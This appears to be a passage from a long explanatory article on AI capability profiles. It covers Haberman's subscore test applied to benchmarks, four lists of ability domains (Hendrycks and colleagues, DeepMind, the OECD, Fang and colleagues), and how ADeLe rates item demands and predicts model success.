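The method relies on the idea of a true score, which is what a test-taker would average over a great many equivalent tests. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its actual scores that comes from differences in true scores, as opposed to luck. Suppose a teacher wants to know a pupil's true algebra score. The obvious estimate is the algebra subscore, but that may come from ten questions. The total comes from a hundred questions, and if algebra goes closely with the rest of mathematics, the total may be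 the better guide even to algebra. Haberman's test is to report the subscore only if

reliability of subscore > (correlation of true subscore with true total)² × reliability of total

The left side is the share of the variation in true subscores that the subscore itself can predict, and the right side is the share that the total can predict.

Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has a reliability of 0.92. If the correlation between the true scores is 0.95, the right side is 0.95² × 0.92, or 0.83, so the total is the better guide and the board shouldn't report the subscore. If the correlation is 0.80, the right side is 0.80² × 0.92, or 0.59, and the subscore is worth reporting. The cutoff is a correlation of about 0.87. Slightly more than doubling the number of questions behind the subscore would raise its reliability from 0.70 to above 0.83, making it worth reporting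 even at a correlation of 0.95 if the total's reliability stayed the same.

A less reliable total score makes subscores easier to justify. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor in a Hugging Face leaderboard, but models' scores on it had a reliability of 0.789. With a correlation of 0.95, the right side would be 0.71. A subscore with a reliability of 0.75 would therefore pass with this total but fail with the total in the worked example.

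No one seems to have published an application of Haberman's test to AI benchmarks, but Ilić and Gignac published the reliabilities and correlations it requires. If the total is the sum of their 12 tests, each rescaled to have the same spread, its reliability is about 0.99. Using this total gives the following results for five of the tests.

| Test | Questions | Reliability | Correlation of true score with true total | Right side of the formula | Report? |
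|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 1,319 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Quantitative reasoning | 51 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Elementary mathematics | 41 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Elementary and high school mathematics | 29 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.79 | No |
| Health knowledge | 719 | 0.97 | 0.995 | 0.98 | No, narrowly |

Of the other seven, five pass, one is too close to call, and one has a published reliability too low to be consistent with its correlations. In total, eight of the 12 tests pass, even though a general factor accounts for 66% of the variance in the same data. A dominant factor and worthwhile subscores can coexist because many AI benchmarks are long. A model can answer 1,319 questions without tiring, and the resulting score is reliable enough to show even a modest difference from the total.

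Haberman's test is a low bar for including a subscore in a profile, because it compares each subscore only with the total. Tests on European history and American history both pass, but they correlate at 0.97, and few readers would want both. The results also apply only to models as varied as the 591 in the sample. Suppose a test has a true variance of 9 and an error variance of 1, for a reliability of 0.90. Among models of similar quality, the true variance might fall to 1 while the error variance stayed the same, and the reliability would then be 0.50. The correlation with the total would probably fall as well, which would help the subscore pass. To learn which scores are worth reporting for the leading models, evaluators would have to repeat the calculation on those models alone, and there are far fewer of them.

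## Where the lists of domains come from

Factor analysis can only sort abilities that someone has already tested, so whoever designs a capability profile needs a list of domains before testing begins. Most designers start from an existing list, such as those made by cognitive scientists, organisations that study work, or psychologists who build intelligence tests. Researchers have also begun to derive lists by sorting the published literature on language models by the abilities it examines. The lists overlap a good deal, but their makers had different purposes, which explains much of what each one leaves out.

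### Abilities from intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure how far AI models are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many meanings. They define AGI as AI whose abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to specify what such an adult can do. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow this theory, whether or not their publishers say so.

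Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory to produce their ten domains. They left out the physical and sensory abilities and split long-term storage and retrieval into two domains. McGrew's list, as given in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, treats storage and retrieval as one ability. The split is useful for language models because a model can recall a vast amount from its training yet retain nothing from yesterday's conversation.

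Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100. The table gives a shortened sample task for each domain and the points that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned in it.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that gives an integral the value 1 | 4 | 10 |
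| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
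| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has smaller, weighted parts. On-the-spot reasoning gives 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or want), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the point for adapting. Speed consists of ten one-point tests, and both models earned points only for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. GPT-4 couldn't attempt most of the tests involving images or sound, and GPT-5 was slow at them.

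The domain scores help explain the 30-point rise between the two models. Ten of the points come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't take in images or sound. Another 13 come from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe some of the evidence about GPT-5's weaknesses. Adam Khoja also co-authored the definition. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of May 2024, scored 43.8%, and people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that poor vision explains most of the lost induction points. On a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture.

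Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and let assessors choose the best tests available at the time, so the total isn't tied to a fixed benchmark. This keeps the definition from becoming outdated as benchmarks do, but it also lets two assessors give the same model different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want to prevent "capability contortions", in which a model's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For example, a developer can make up for missing long-term memory by feeding the model a long record of past work each time. This uses a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail on tasks that take days or weeks. Similarly, a model that searches the web may give correct answers even though its own recall is unreliable. Testing only the finished work would miss both weaknesses, so their definition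 includes separate tests of memory.

The list leaves out the specialised knowledge that many jobs require, because it is meant to describe a human-level mind, not to predict which jobs AI will automate. It also has no separate domain for social ability, which it covers through commonsense knowledge, the recognition of facial expressions, and theory of mind, which is worth 2 points. The sample tasks are all in English and, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, are not culturally neutral.

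Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have published no official scores since those for GPT-5. In August 2026 their website still showed only the original two models. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### Turning ten scores back into a percentage

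Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A model could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and this kind of amnesia would make it far less useful than the total suggests. They recommend publishing the profile as well, but many readers will remember only the 57%, since it appears in the paper's abstract.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the scores, based on the generalised mean:

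Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here each x is a domain score between 0 and 1, and p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the plain average. As p falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards negative infinity, it approaches the minimum. For GPT-5's ten scores, the result is 57% when p is 1, 49% when p is 0.5 and 20% when p is 0.1. When p is 0 or less, the result is 0%, because one of the ten scores is zero.

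The proposal averages over a range of values of p instead of choosing one. This gives GPT-5 about 24%, based on a version of its scores that added up to 58%. The lower figure better reflects the view that every domain is essential, but it depends heavily on whether a score is exactly zero. Two reasonable assessors could easily differ by a point, and giving GPT-5 one point instead of zero for long-term memory storage would have raised the plain total from 57% to 58% and the geometric mean from 0 to 49%.

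*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their domains from a theory that they can't revise to get the verdict they want. (They are not wholly independent of the theory, since McGrew is one of their co-authors.) But the paper objects more broadly that the theory doesn't settle how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains, what memory a model may use during a test or how to combine the results. Each of these choices can affect whether a model counts as AGI.

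A model's score can depend heavily on what memory it is allowed to use. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone assessing Astra's on-the-spot reasoning would have to decide which score to count, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory offers no guidance on this.

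### Faculties from cognitive science

A list based on intelligence tests may neglect abilities that nearly everyone has, because these tests measure differences between people. Cognitive scientists study how people pay attention, learn and control their own thinking, whether or not people differ in these abilities. Google DeepMind drew on cognitive science, psychology and neuroscience for the framework it published in March 2026.

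*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks. Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, which need several of the others at once. To solve a problem, for instance, a system has to understand it, retrieve relevant knowledge, break the problem into smaller goals, plan the steps and carry them out.

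Separate scores for the basic faculties could help explain why a system failed at problem solving, by showing whether it lacked knowledge or a plan. Composite scores are still necessary because a system might do well on each basic faculty but combine them poorly.

The appendix divides the faculties much more finely. It puts knowledge of law, medicine, coding and history under memory, along with the ability to remember where things were in a room. A hospital could therefore learn little about a model's medical knowledge from a single memory score. The appendix places working memory under executive functions because it also involves attention and sometimes reasoning. Memory includes forgetting, because keeping outdated information makes it harder for a system to store and retrieve what it needs.

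Learning and memory are hard to separate in a test, but either can fail without the other. A system that can't update what it knows has a learning problem, while one that takes in a new fact and later loses it has a memory problem. DeepMind applies this distinction to a system's behavior and makes no claim about the mechanism behind it.

The framework doesn't count speed as a faculty because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. DeepMind still wants evaluators to record it for every faculty, since a system that books a flight in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. The framework also omits creativity because people disagree about how to define and measure it. A common definition requires a product to be both new and good, but judging whether something new is good is highly subjective. The list does include some abilities that creativity draws on, such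 as switching between ways of thinking.

The framework also does not cover propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. Social cognition includes the ability to deceive and to persuade, but a high score for either would not mean that the system often deceives people. Evaluators would have to investigate that separately.

DeepMind has not yet used this list to profile a real system, and its published examples are hypothetical. Good benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but there are large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. DeepMind wants new private tests that isolate particular abilities and vary in format and difficulty. Outside auditors would check both the tests and the results. Evaluators would then give the same tasks to a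 broad sample of adults for comparison.

DeepMind prefers to test a system with the tools its developer has built in, because people will use it that way and outsiders often can't separate the parts. But if a system looks up historical events on the internet during a memory test, the test measures its search ability instead of its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search as a workaround that hides weak recall. The two frameworks could therefore give the same system quite different memory scores, even if they defined memory identically.

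DeepMind's researchers also admit that they don't yet know how the faculties relate to practical work. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some tasks that most people can do. For example, one that can't plan should struggle with long projects. This hypothesis is plausible, but nobody can test it properly until there are tests for the faculties.

### Capabilities for work and policy

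The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 to give ministers and school planners a description of AI they could use without interpreting benchmark results. The indicators cover a small number of abilities. Economists often study automation by asking which tasks a machine can do, but a modern economy has thousands of tasks, and most need several abilities at once. The OECD included physical abilities because many jobs require them.

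Each of the nine domains has a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages with a search engine, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD gave the best AI of November 2024 the following levels.

| Domain | Level | What held AI back, or earned it the level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models knew a great deal but still made things up and reasoned unreliably |
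| Social interaction | 2 | Language models remembered past exchanges but had limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs excelled in narrow fields, and language models were too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | A game-playing program had found surprising new strategies |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Models struggled to evaluate their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Models generalised from stored knowledge but didn't learn through interaction with the world |
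| Vision | 3 | Systems coped with modest changes in lighting and shape, but not with large ones |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms worked in tightly controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robots couldn't reliably do multi-step tasks or work with people |

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and 25 others reviewed them. The experts used benchmark results and competitions where they could, but social interaction and creativity had almost no formal tests, so those ratings are largely judgement. The OECD also drafted an indicator for consciousness, which it described in a technical report but left out of the release.

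The nine levels aren't a capability profile of any one model, because the experts rated the best AI of any kind in each domain. Creativity is at Level 3 because of AlphaZero, a 2017 program that taught itself board games, while the OECD considers language models typical of Level 2. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both reached Level 2 for social interaction, although AIBO has a body and basic perception and GPT-4o is much better at solving problems.

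The levels also mean different things in different domains. On the knowledge scale, AI stops making up facts at Level 5, while on the metacognition scale it learns to evaluate knowledge critically at Level 3. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. The OECD acknowledges both problems and calls the indicators a beta version. Until it resolves them, a score of 3 in vision and 2 in problem solving is not good evidence that AI sees better than it solves problems.

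The rule for awarding a level is unclear. The OECD writes in one chapter that a system must reliably have most of the abilities described at a level, and in another that AI at a given level can reproduce all of them. Language models were on the border between Levels 2 and 3 for language, and the experts gave them a 3 because they had most of the Level 3 abilities. Under the stricter rule, they would presumably have received a 2.

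Everything in the table is at Level 2 or 3. This is partly by design, since the experts put what AI had already achieved at the bottom of each scale and what remained at the top. But with so few steps in use, the scales can't show much progress from year to year, or much unevenness between domains. Their advantage is that each number comes with a description. Someone who reads that manipulation is at Level 2 can look up that a robot at this level can handle moderately pliable objects if there isn't too much clutter and the task doesn't have to be done quickly.

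The ratings are now two years old. The experts considered an early preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but not its successors. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed updating the indicators as one of the project's two priorities for that year. The OECD doesn't appear to have published new levels since, although it has used the nine domains to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI.

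### Skills from the research literature

Another way to draw up a list is to survey what researchers have written. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) built a list of 14 domains and 91 narrower skills from research on human cognition, then used it to classify thousands of papers about language models.

Fang and colleagues based their list on abilities that recur in the main textbooks of psychology and neuroscience. Ten research assistants then searched for influential work on each ability from the previous 50 years. Fang and colleagues merged abilities that overlapped and dropped those with no counterpart in a language model's behaviour, such as fine motor control. They split language into two domains, literal meaning and meaning that depends on context, such as hints, politeness and figures of speech. Psychologists don't always treat cultural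 competence and moral reasoning as separate domains, but Fang and colleagues did because people use language models across many cultures and in situations where moral judgement matters.

The domains form three layers. The primitive layer contains abilities that appear early in childhood and support many others. The constructed layer builds on these, and the integrative layer coordinates abilities from both. Moral reasoning, for instance, is in the integrative layer because judging an action often requires working out what the person intended, which is part of theory of mind. Fang and colleagues considered both which abilities support others and the order in which children develop them, and gave more weight to support when the two conflicted.

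These layers describe people, and language models needn't follow the same order. Models can solve hard reasoning problems and still miscount. Fang and colleagues suggest using the layers to generate hypotheses. For example, if a model fails at planning, an evaluator could test whether problems with memory or attention are the cause. Fang and colleagues haven't tested whether improving an ability in a lower layer improves those above it.

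Fang and colleagues started with 31,505 papers from four leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, and kept 15,934 that dealt with language models. Three AI models labelled every paper, and a fourth settled the cases where they disagreed too much. Two cognitive scientists also labelled a sample of 50. The reported agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves room for error in the smaller domains. The table gives the share of papers that directly studied each domain, and the narrower skill that appeared most often in those papers.

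| Layer | Domain | Share of papers | Most studied skill | Share of the domain's papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception | 12.3% | Recognising features and patterns | 99% |
| Primitive | Attention | 4.5% | Selecting what is relevant | 99% |
| Primitive | Memory | 5.7% | Working memory | 69% |
| Constructed | Language: literal meaning | 22.3% | Combining the meanings of words | 91% |
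| Constructed | Language: meaning in context | 3.5% | Fitting language to the situation | 98% |
| Constructed | Reasoning | 21.3% | Deduction | 68% |
| Constructed | Emotion | 1.0% | Recognising emotions | 99% |
| Constructed | Theory of mind | 0.7% | Taking another's perspective | 82% |
| Integrative | Metacognition | 3.0% | Monitoring one's own thinking | 98% |
| Integrative | Social reasoning and interaction | 1.8% | Combining social information | 82% |
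| Integrative | Planning and decision-making | 13.5% | Comparing and choosing options | 93% |
| Integrative | Creativity and innovation | 0.5% | Coming up with ideas | 100% |
| Integrative | Cultural competence | 0.6% | Using knowledge of a culture | 100% |
| Integrative | Moral reasoning | 0.6% | Making moral judgements | 100% |

These paper counts show where a profile could draw on existing research and where it would have little to work with, but they don't measure how good models are at anything. The thin coverage of metacognition and social ability matches two of the gaps that DeepMind reports. Attention is less well covered than its 722 papers suggest, because only 22% of them deal with sustaining attention over time. An attention score based on existing tests would probably measure a model's ability to ignore distractions much better than its ability to stay on task for hours.

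The survey can also show which domains researchers study together. If theory of mind and social reasoning were unrelated topics, the number of papers on both should be about

114 × 281 / 15,934 = 2.0

where 114 papers study theory of mind and 281 study social reasoning. The actual number is 62, or about 31 times as many. More than half of the papers on theory of mind therefore also deal with social reasoning. Researchers may combine them because the abilities are hard to tell apart or simply because the same people are interested in both, so the figure is a reason to check whether two scores are needed, and not a reason to merge them.

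### The four lists side by side

The lists have similar lengths, with nine, ten, ten and 14 domains, but they group the same abilities differently. (Zhou and colleagues made another list, ADeLe's 18 demand scales, for rating individual test items.) In the table below, "own domain" means an ability would get its own score, and "part of" means it would share a score with other abilities.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | OECD | Fang and colleagues |
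|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Own domain | Own domain | Part of problem solving and language | Own domain |
| Memory | Three domains | Own domain, with working memory elsewhere | Shared with knowledge and learning | Own domain |
| General knowledge | Own domain | Part of memory | Shared with learning and memory | No separate domain |
| Language | Reading and writing, with speech under hearing | Part of perception and generation | Own domain | Two domains |
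| Mathematics | Own domain | Part of reasoning and problem solving | Part of problem solving | No separate domain |
| Vision | Own domain | Part of perception | Own domain | Part of perception |
| Social ability | Mostly part of reasoning | Own domain | Own domain | Several domains |
| Metacognition | No separate domain | Own domain | Shared with critical thinking | Own domain |
| Attention | No separate domain | Own domain | No separate domain | Own domain |
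| Speed | Own domain | Left out, but recorded separately | No separate domain | No separate domain |
| Creativity | Partly under memory retrieval, as fluency of ideas | Left out, apart from some of its components | Own domain | Own domain |
| Physical skill | Left out | Motor control, as part of generation | Two domains | Left out |

All four lists cover reasoning, memory, language, vision and some kind of social ability. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four began with research on people, often the same research. An ability that matters for AI but has no human counterpart could be missing from all of them. DeepMind gives direct image generation as an example of something AI systems can do and people can't. Hendrycks and colleagues do award 3 of their 100 points for producing pictures and short videos, which is odd because they base their definition on what a well-educated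 adult can do.

The lists disagree mostly because they have different purposes. The OECD needs to include physical skill because it wants to compare AI with the demands of jobs, while Fang and colleagues can leave it out because they study language models. Whether to include speed is harder to settle. Human intelligence tests have long included it, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it, but a model's speed can change when its developer buys better chips, without any change to the model. Buyers will still want to know the speed, so DeepMind's approach of recording it beside the other scores seems better for a profile.

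Dividing an ability into more domains also gives it more weight in an equally weighted total. Three of the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues are memory domains, so memory makes up 30% of their total. In an equally weighted total of DeepMind's ten faculties, it would make up 10%, or somewhat more if working memory were included. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated memory as a single domain and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-4's total would have been 29% instead of 27%, and GPT-5's 65% instead of 57%.

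## From test answers to a score in each domain

Once the domains are chosen, the simplest way to score a model in each one is to assign every benchmark to a single domain and average the results. Logic puzzles and law-school admission questions might go under reasoning, and a trivia quiz under general knowledge. Zhou and colleagues point out that the radar charts in AI papers, which have a spoke for each ability, usually show such averages.

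Such an average is a good measure of reasoning only if the items require little besides reasoning. Suppose half the items in a reasoning test are abstract puzzles and the other half are puzzles about drug doses, which also require medical knowledge. Model D solves 90% of the abstract puzzles and 20% of the medical ones, so its average is 55%. Model E solves 60% of each, so its average is 60%. E gets the higher reasoning score, although D reasons much better when the puzzle isn't about medicine.

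The average also depends on how hard the items are. Zhou and colleagues cite a small DeepSeek model that solved 61.8% of the easy problems in OlymMATH, a benchmark of olympiad-style mathematics, and 13.3% of the hard ones. A model that scores 70% for logic and 50% for critical thinking therefore isn't necessarily better at logic, because the logic tests may have been easier.

To do better, an evaluator needs to know how much of each ability each item requires. ADeLe gets this information by rating the items against written descriptions, while multidimensional item response theory gets much of it from the answers of many models.

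### How ADeLe rates an item

Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) wrote a rubric for each of their 18 scales. Each rubric defines one kind of demand, describes levels from 0 to 5+, and gives three sample items for each level. They adapted the cognitive scales from an earlier list based on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research, and left out abilities, such as hearing, that don't apply to text.

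| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Attention and learning | Finding specific details; forming concepts and abstractions |
| Language | Understanding; expression |
| Metacognition | Picking out relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
| Reasoning | Logical; quantitative; spatial |
| Social ability | Working out what others think, want and feel |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences; applied sciences; everyday knowledge |
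| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

Level 0 means an item doesn't need the ability. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues intended that about a tenth as many people could answer items at each level as at the level below, though only tests on people can show whether the levels follow that rule.

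One item can have very different levels on different scales. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this item might be level 4 for social ability and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Atypicality and volume affect whether a model succeeds, though they aren't abilities. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in a textbook, where a model could have memorised the answer. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the item. Ten easy sums in one item require no more quantitative skill than one easy sum, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake. Zhou and colleagues also record a nineteenth number, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question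 with four options.

The researchers collected questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 tasks that range from medical calculations to puzzles about who is lying. They chose benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75% and which had answers a computer could check. The initial set had 21,996 items. GPT-4o helped to remove those that looked ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, but the cleaning was rather rough. A researcher checked 50 items that GPT-4o had flagged for wrong answers in the key, and agreed on 16, disagreed on three and couldn't tell for the other 31. After further checks, 16,108 items remained.

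GPT-4o then rated every item on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received the rubric and the item, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. A person took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single scale, so rating them all by hand would have taken roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, 50 for each scale. Three people rated each item independently. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed, and otherwise they took a majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for ratings as scattered as random ones:

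agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

Agreement among the five human raters averaged 0.83 before any discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. Researchers generally regard 0.7 as good, but the index can be high even when ratings differ. On a six-level scale, random ratings have a variance of 2.92 and two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so their agreement is 1 − 0.5/2.92, or 0.83. An average of 0.86 is therefore compatible with many one-level disagreements. The five raters had also helped write the paper, so they may have understood the rubrics better than outsiders would.

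Some disagreements are larger. The people gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 0 for applied science, and GPT-4o gave it a 4. Perhaps the people counted biology as a natural science, while GPT-4o's score reflected the question's connection to medicine.

The ratings do not depend heavily on the choice of rater. When Zhou and colleagues repeated them with DeepSeek-V3, its average agreement with the human consensus was 0.83. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it was 0.74. When GPT-4o rated 200 multiple-choice items again with the options in a different order, its agreement with its earlier ratings was 0.92.

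### From demand levels to ability levels

Once the items are rated, an evaluator gives them to a model and measures how its success rate changes as each demand rises. Ideally, the evaluator would compare items that differ in only one demand, but six levels on 18 scales make about 100 trillion combinations, and items that demand only one ability are rare.

Zhou and colleagues use a simpler rule. They calculate the success rate at level 3 for natural science, for example, using only items rated 3 for natural science and no more than 3 on any other scale. They exclude an item rated 3 for natural science and 5 for applied science, because a model might fail it for lack of applied science knowledge. For natural science, 3,785 of the 16,108 items pass this filter.

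They then fit a curve to the success rates at the different levels:

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(slope × (demand level − ability level)))

This is the Rasch formula with a slope, fitted to one model across many items. A steeper slope means that the demand better predicts whether the model succeeds. The calculation uses only that model's answers, so testing other models doesn't change its ability level.

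Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point to every curve, with a success rate of zero at level 20, and give it half of the total weight. This ensures that the curve eventually falls. If a strong model still succeeds on most items at level 5, the level at which its success rate would fall to 50% depends heavily on the artificial point, so ability levels above 5 are extrapolations.

Strictly, the published ability level is the area under the curve. This area is almost the same as the 50% point when the curve starts near 100%, as it does for capable models, but the two can be quite different for weak models. For example, a curve with a slope of 0.5 that crosses 50% at level 1 has an area of 1.95. Using the area avoids negative ability levels but makes weak models look somewhat better.

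### What the item filter misses

The filter drops items on which another demand is higher, but keeps those on which another demand is equally high. Suppose a model knows all of natural science but has an ability level of only 3 for logic, and every science item needs as much logic as science. With a slope of 1, the model would succeed on 73% of items at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 27% at level 4. All of its failures would come from logic, but its science curve would be identical to its logic curve, so ADeLe would report an ability level of 3 for science.

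If half the science items at each level needed no logic, the same model would succeed on about 63% of items at level 4, and its reported science level would be much higher. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rule makes the results depend on how the demands are correlated in the set of items, and that the curves may fit poorly when items mix many demands.

Their items tend to mix demands. The demand for abstraction, for example, correlates above 0.8 with two other demands, so an ability level for abstraction probably reflects logic and critical thinking as well.

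This limits what the earlier example shows. Extra copies of the hardest items left Llama-3.1-405B's ability level for natural science unchanged, but copies have the same mix of other demands as the originals. New science items that needed less logic could change the ability level, even if they had the same science ratings as the originals.

The spatial reasoning scale has a more basic weakness. Among the items that passed the filter, Zhou and colleagues found that success fell as demand rose on every scale except this one. They attribute this to a shortage of suitable items, which seems likely, since most of the benchmarks had little to do with space. Even so, the ability levels for spatial reasoning deserve little trust for now.

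### What size and step-by-step reasoning changed

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, ranging from OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the items correctly, to o1, which answered 84%. Five were Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Four were small DeepSeek models, made by training existing models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

Larger models had higher ability levels for knowledge, as one would expect if they can store more facts. The gains were small among the largest models in each family. For example, Llama with 405 billion parameters was only slightly ahead of Llama with 90 billion on nearly every scale.

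The reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and picking out relevant information. They also did better at social ability, even a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues found this surprising. One explanation is that social questions often require keeping track of the difference between what is true and what each person believes.

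Zhou and colleagues told the non-reasoning models to reason step by step too, but limited their answers to 2,000 tokens (word fragments), while the reasoning models could use 16,384. The reasoning models' gains could therefore come from their extra training, the higher token limit or both. The result for social ability is also based on only about 300 items.

### Predicting which items a model will get right

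A profile is more useful if it predicts how a model will do on something new. Zhou and colleagues tested a related claim, that an item's demand ratings predict whether a given model will answer it correctly.

For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees, to estimate the model's chance of success on an item. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the item's ratings, such as whether the demand for logic is above 3. The forest used the 18 demand ratings and the chance of a wrong guess, but not the model's ability levels, so the results are evidence for the ratings more than for the profiles.

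The main measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of a correct answer to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

Suppose a predictor gives a 90%, 70% and 40% chance of a correct answer to three items that the model gets right, and 60% and 20% to two that it gets wrong. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the predictor gives the right answer the higher chance in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A predictor that uses only the model's average accuracy always scores 0.5, because it gives every item the same chance.

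Zhou and colleagues ran three versions of the test. In the easiest, the forest was trained on other items from the same tasks. In the next, they withheld whole tasks from training, and in the hardest, they withheld whole benchmarks. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks, 0.85 on unseen tasks and 0.83 on unseen benchmarks. For o1, it was 0.85, 0.81 and 0.71.

They compared the forest with two predictors that used the question's text. One was another random forest, which used the average of numerical codes for the words in the question. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to predict success directly. They later added simpler comparisons, including a single GPT-4o rating of each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

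| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demand ratings and chance of a wrong guess | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only atypicality, volume and chance of a wrong guess | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

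The demand ratings did no better than the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new material. The word codes did slightly worse than chance on unseen benchmarks, presumably because they reflected the vocabulary of particular benchmarks. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training and testing the forest for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama.

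The predicted chances were also close to the actual success rates. If a predictor gives a group of items a 70% chance, the model should get about 70% right. The forest's chances were off by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unseen benchmarks. The trained Llama model's were off by about four and 12 points, respectively.

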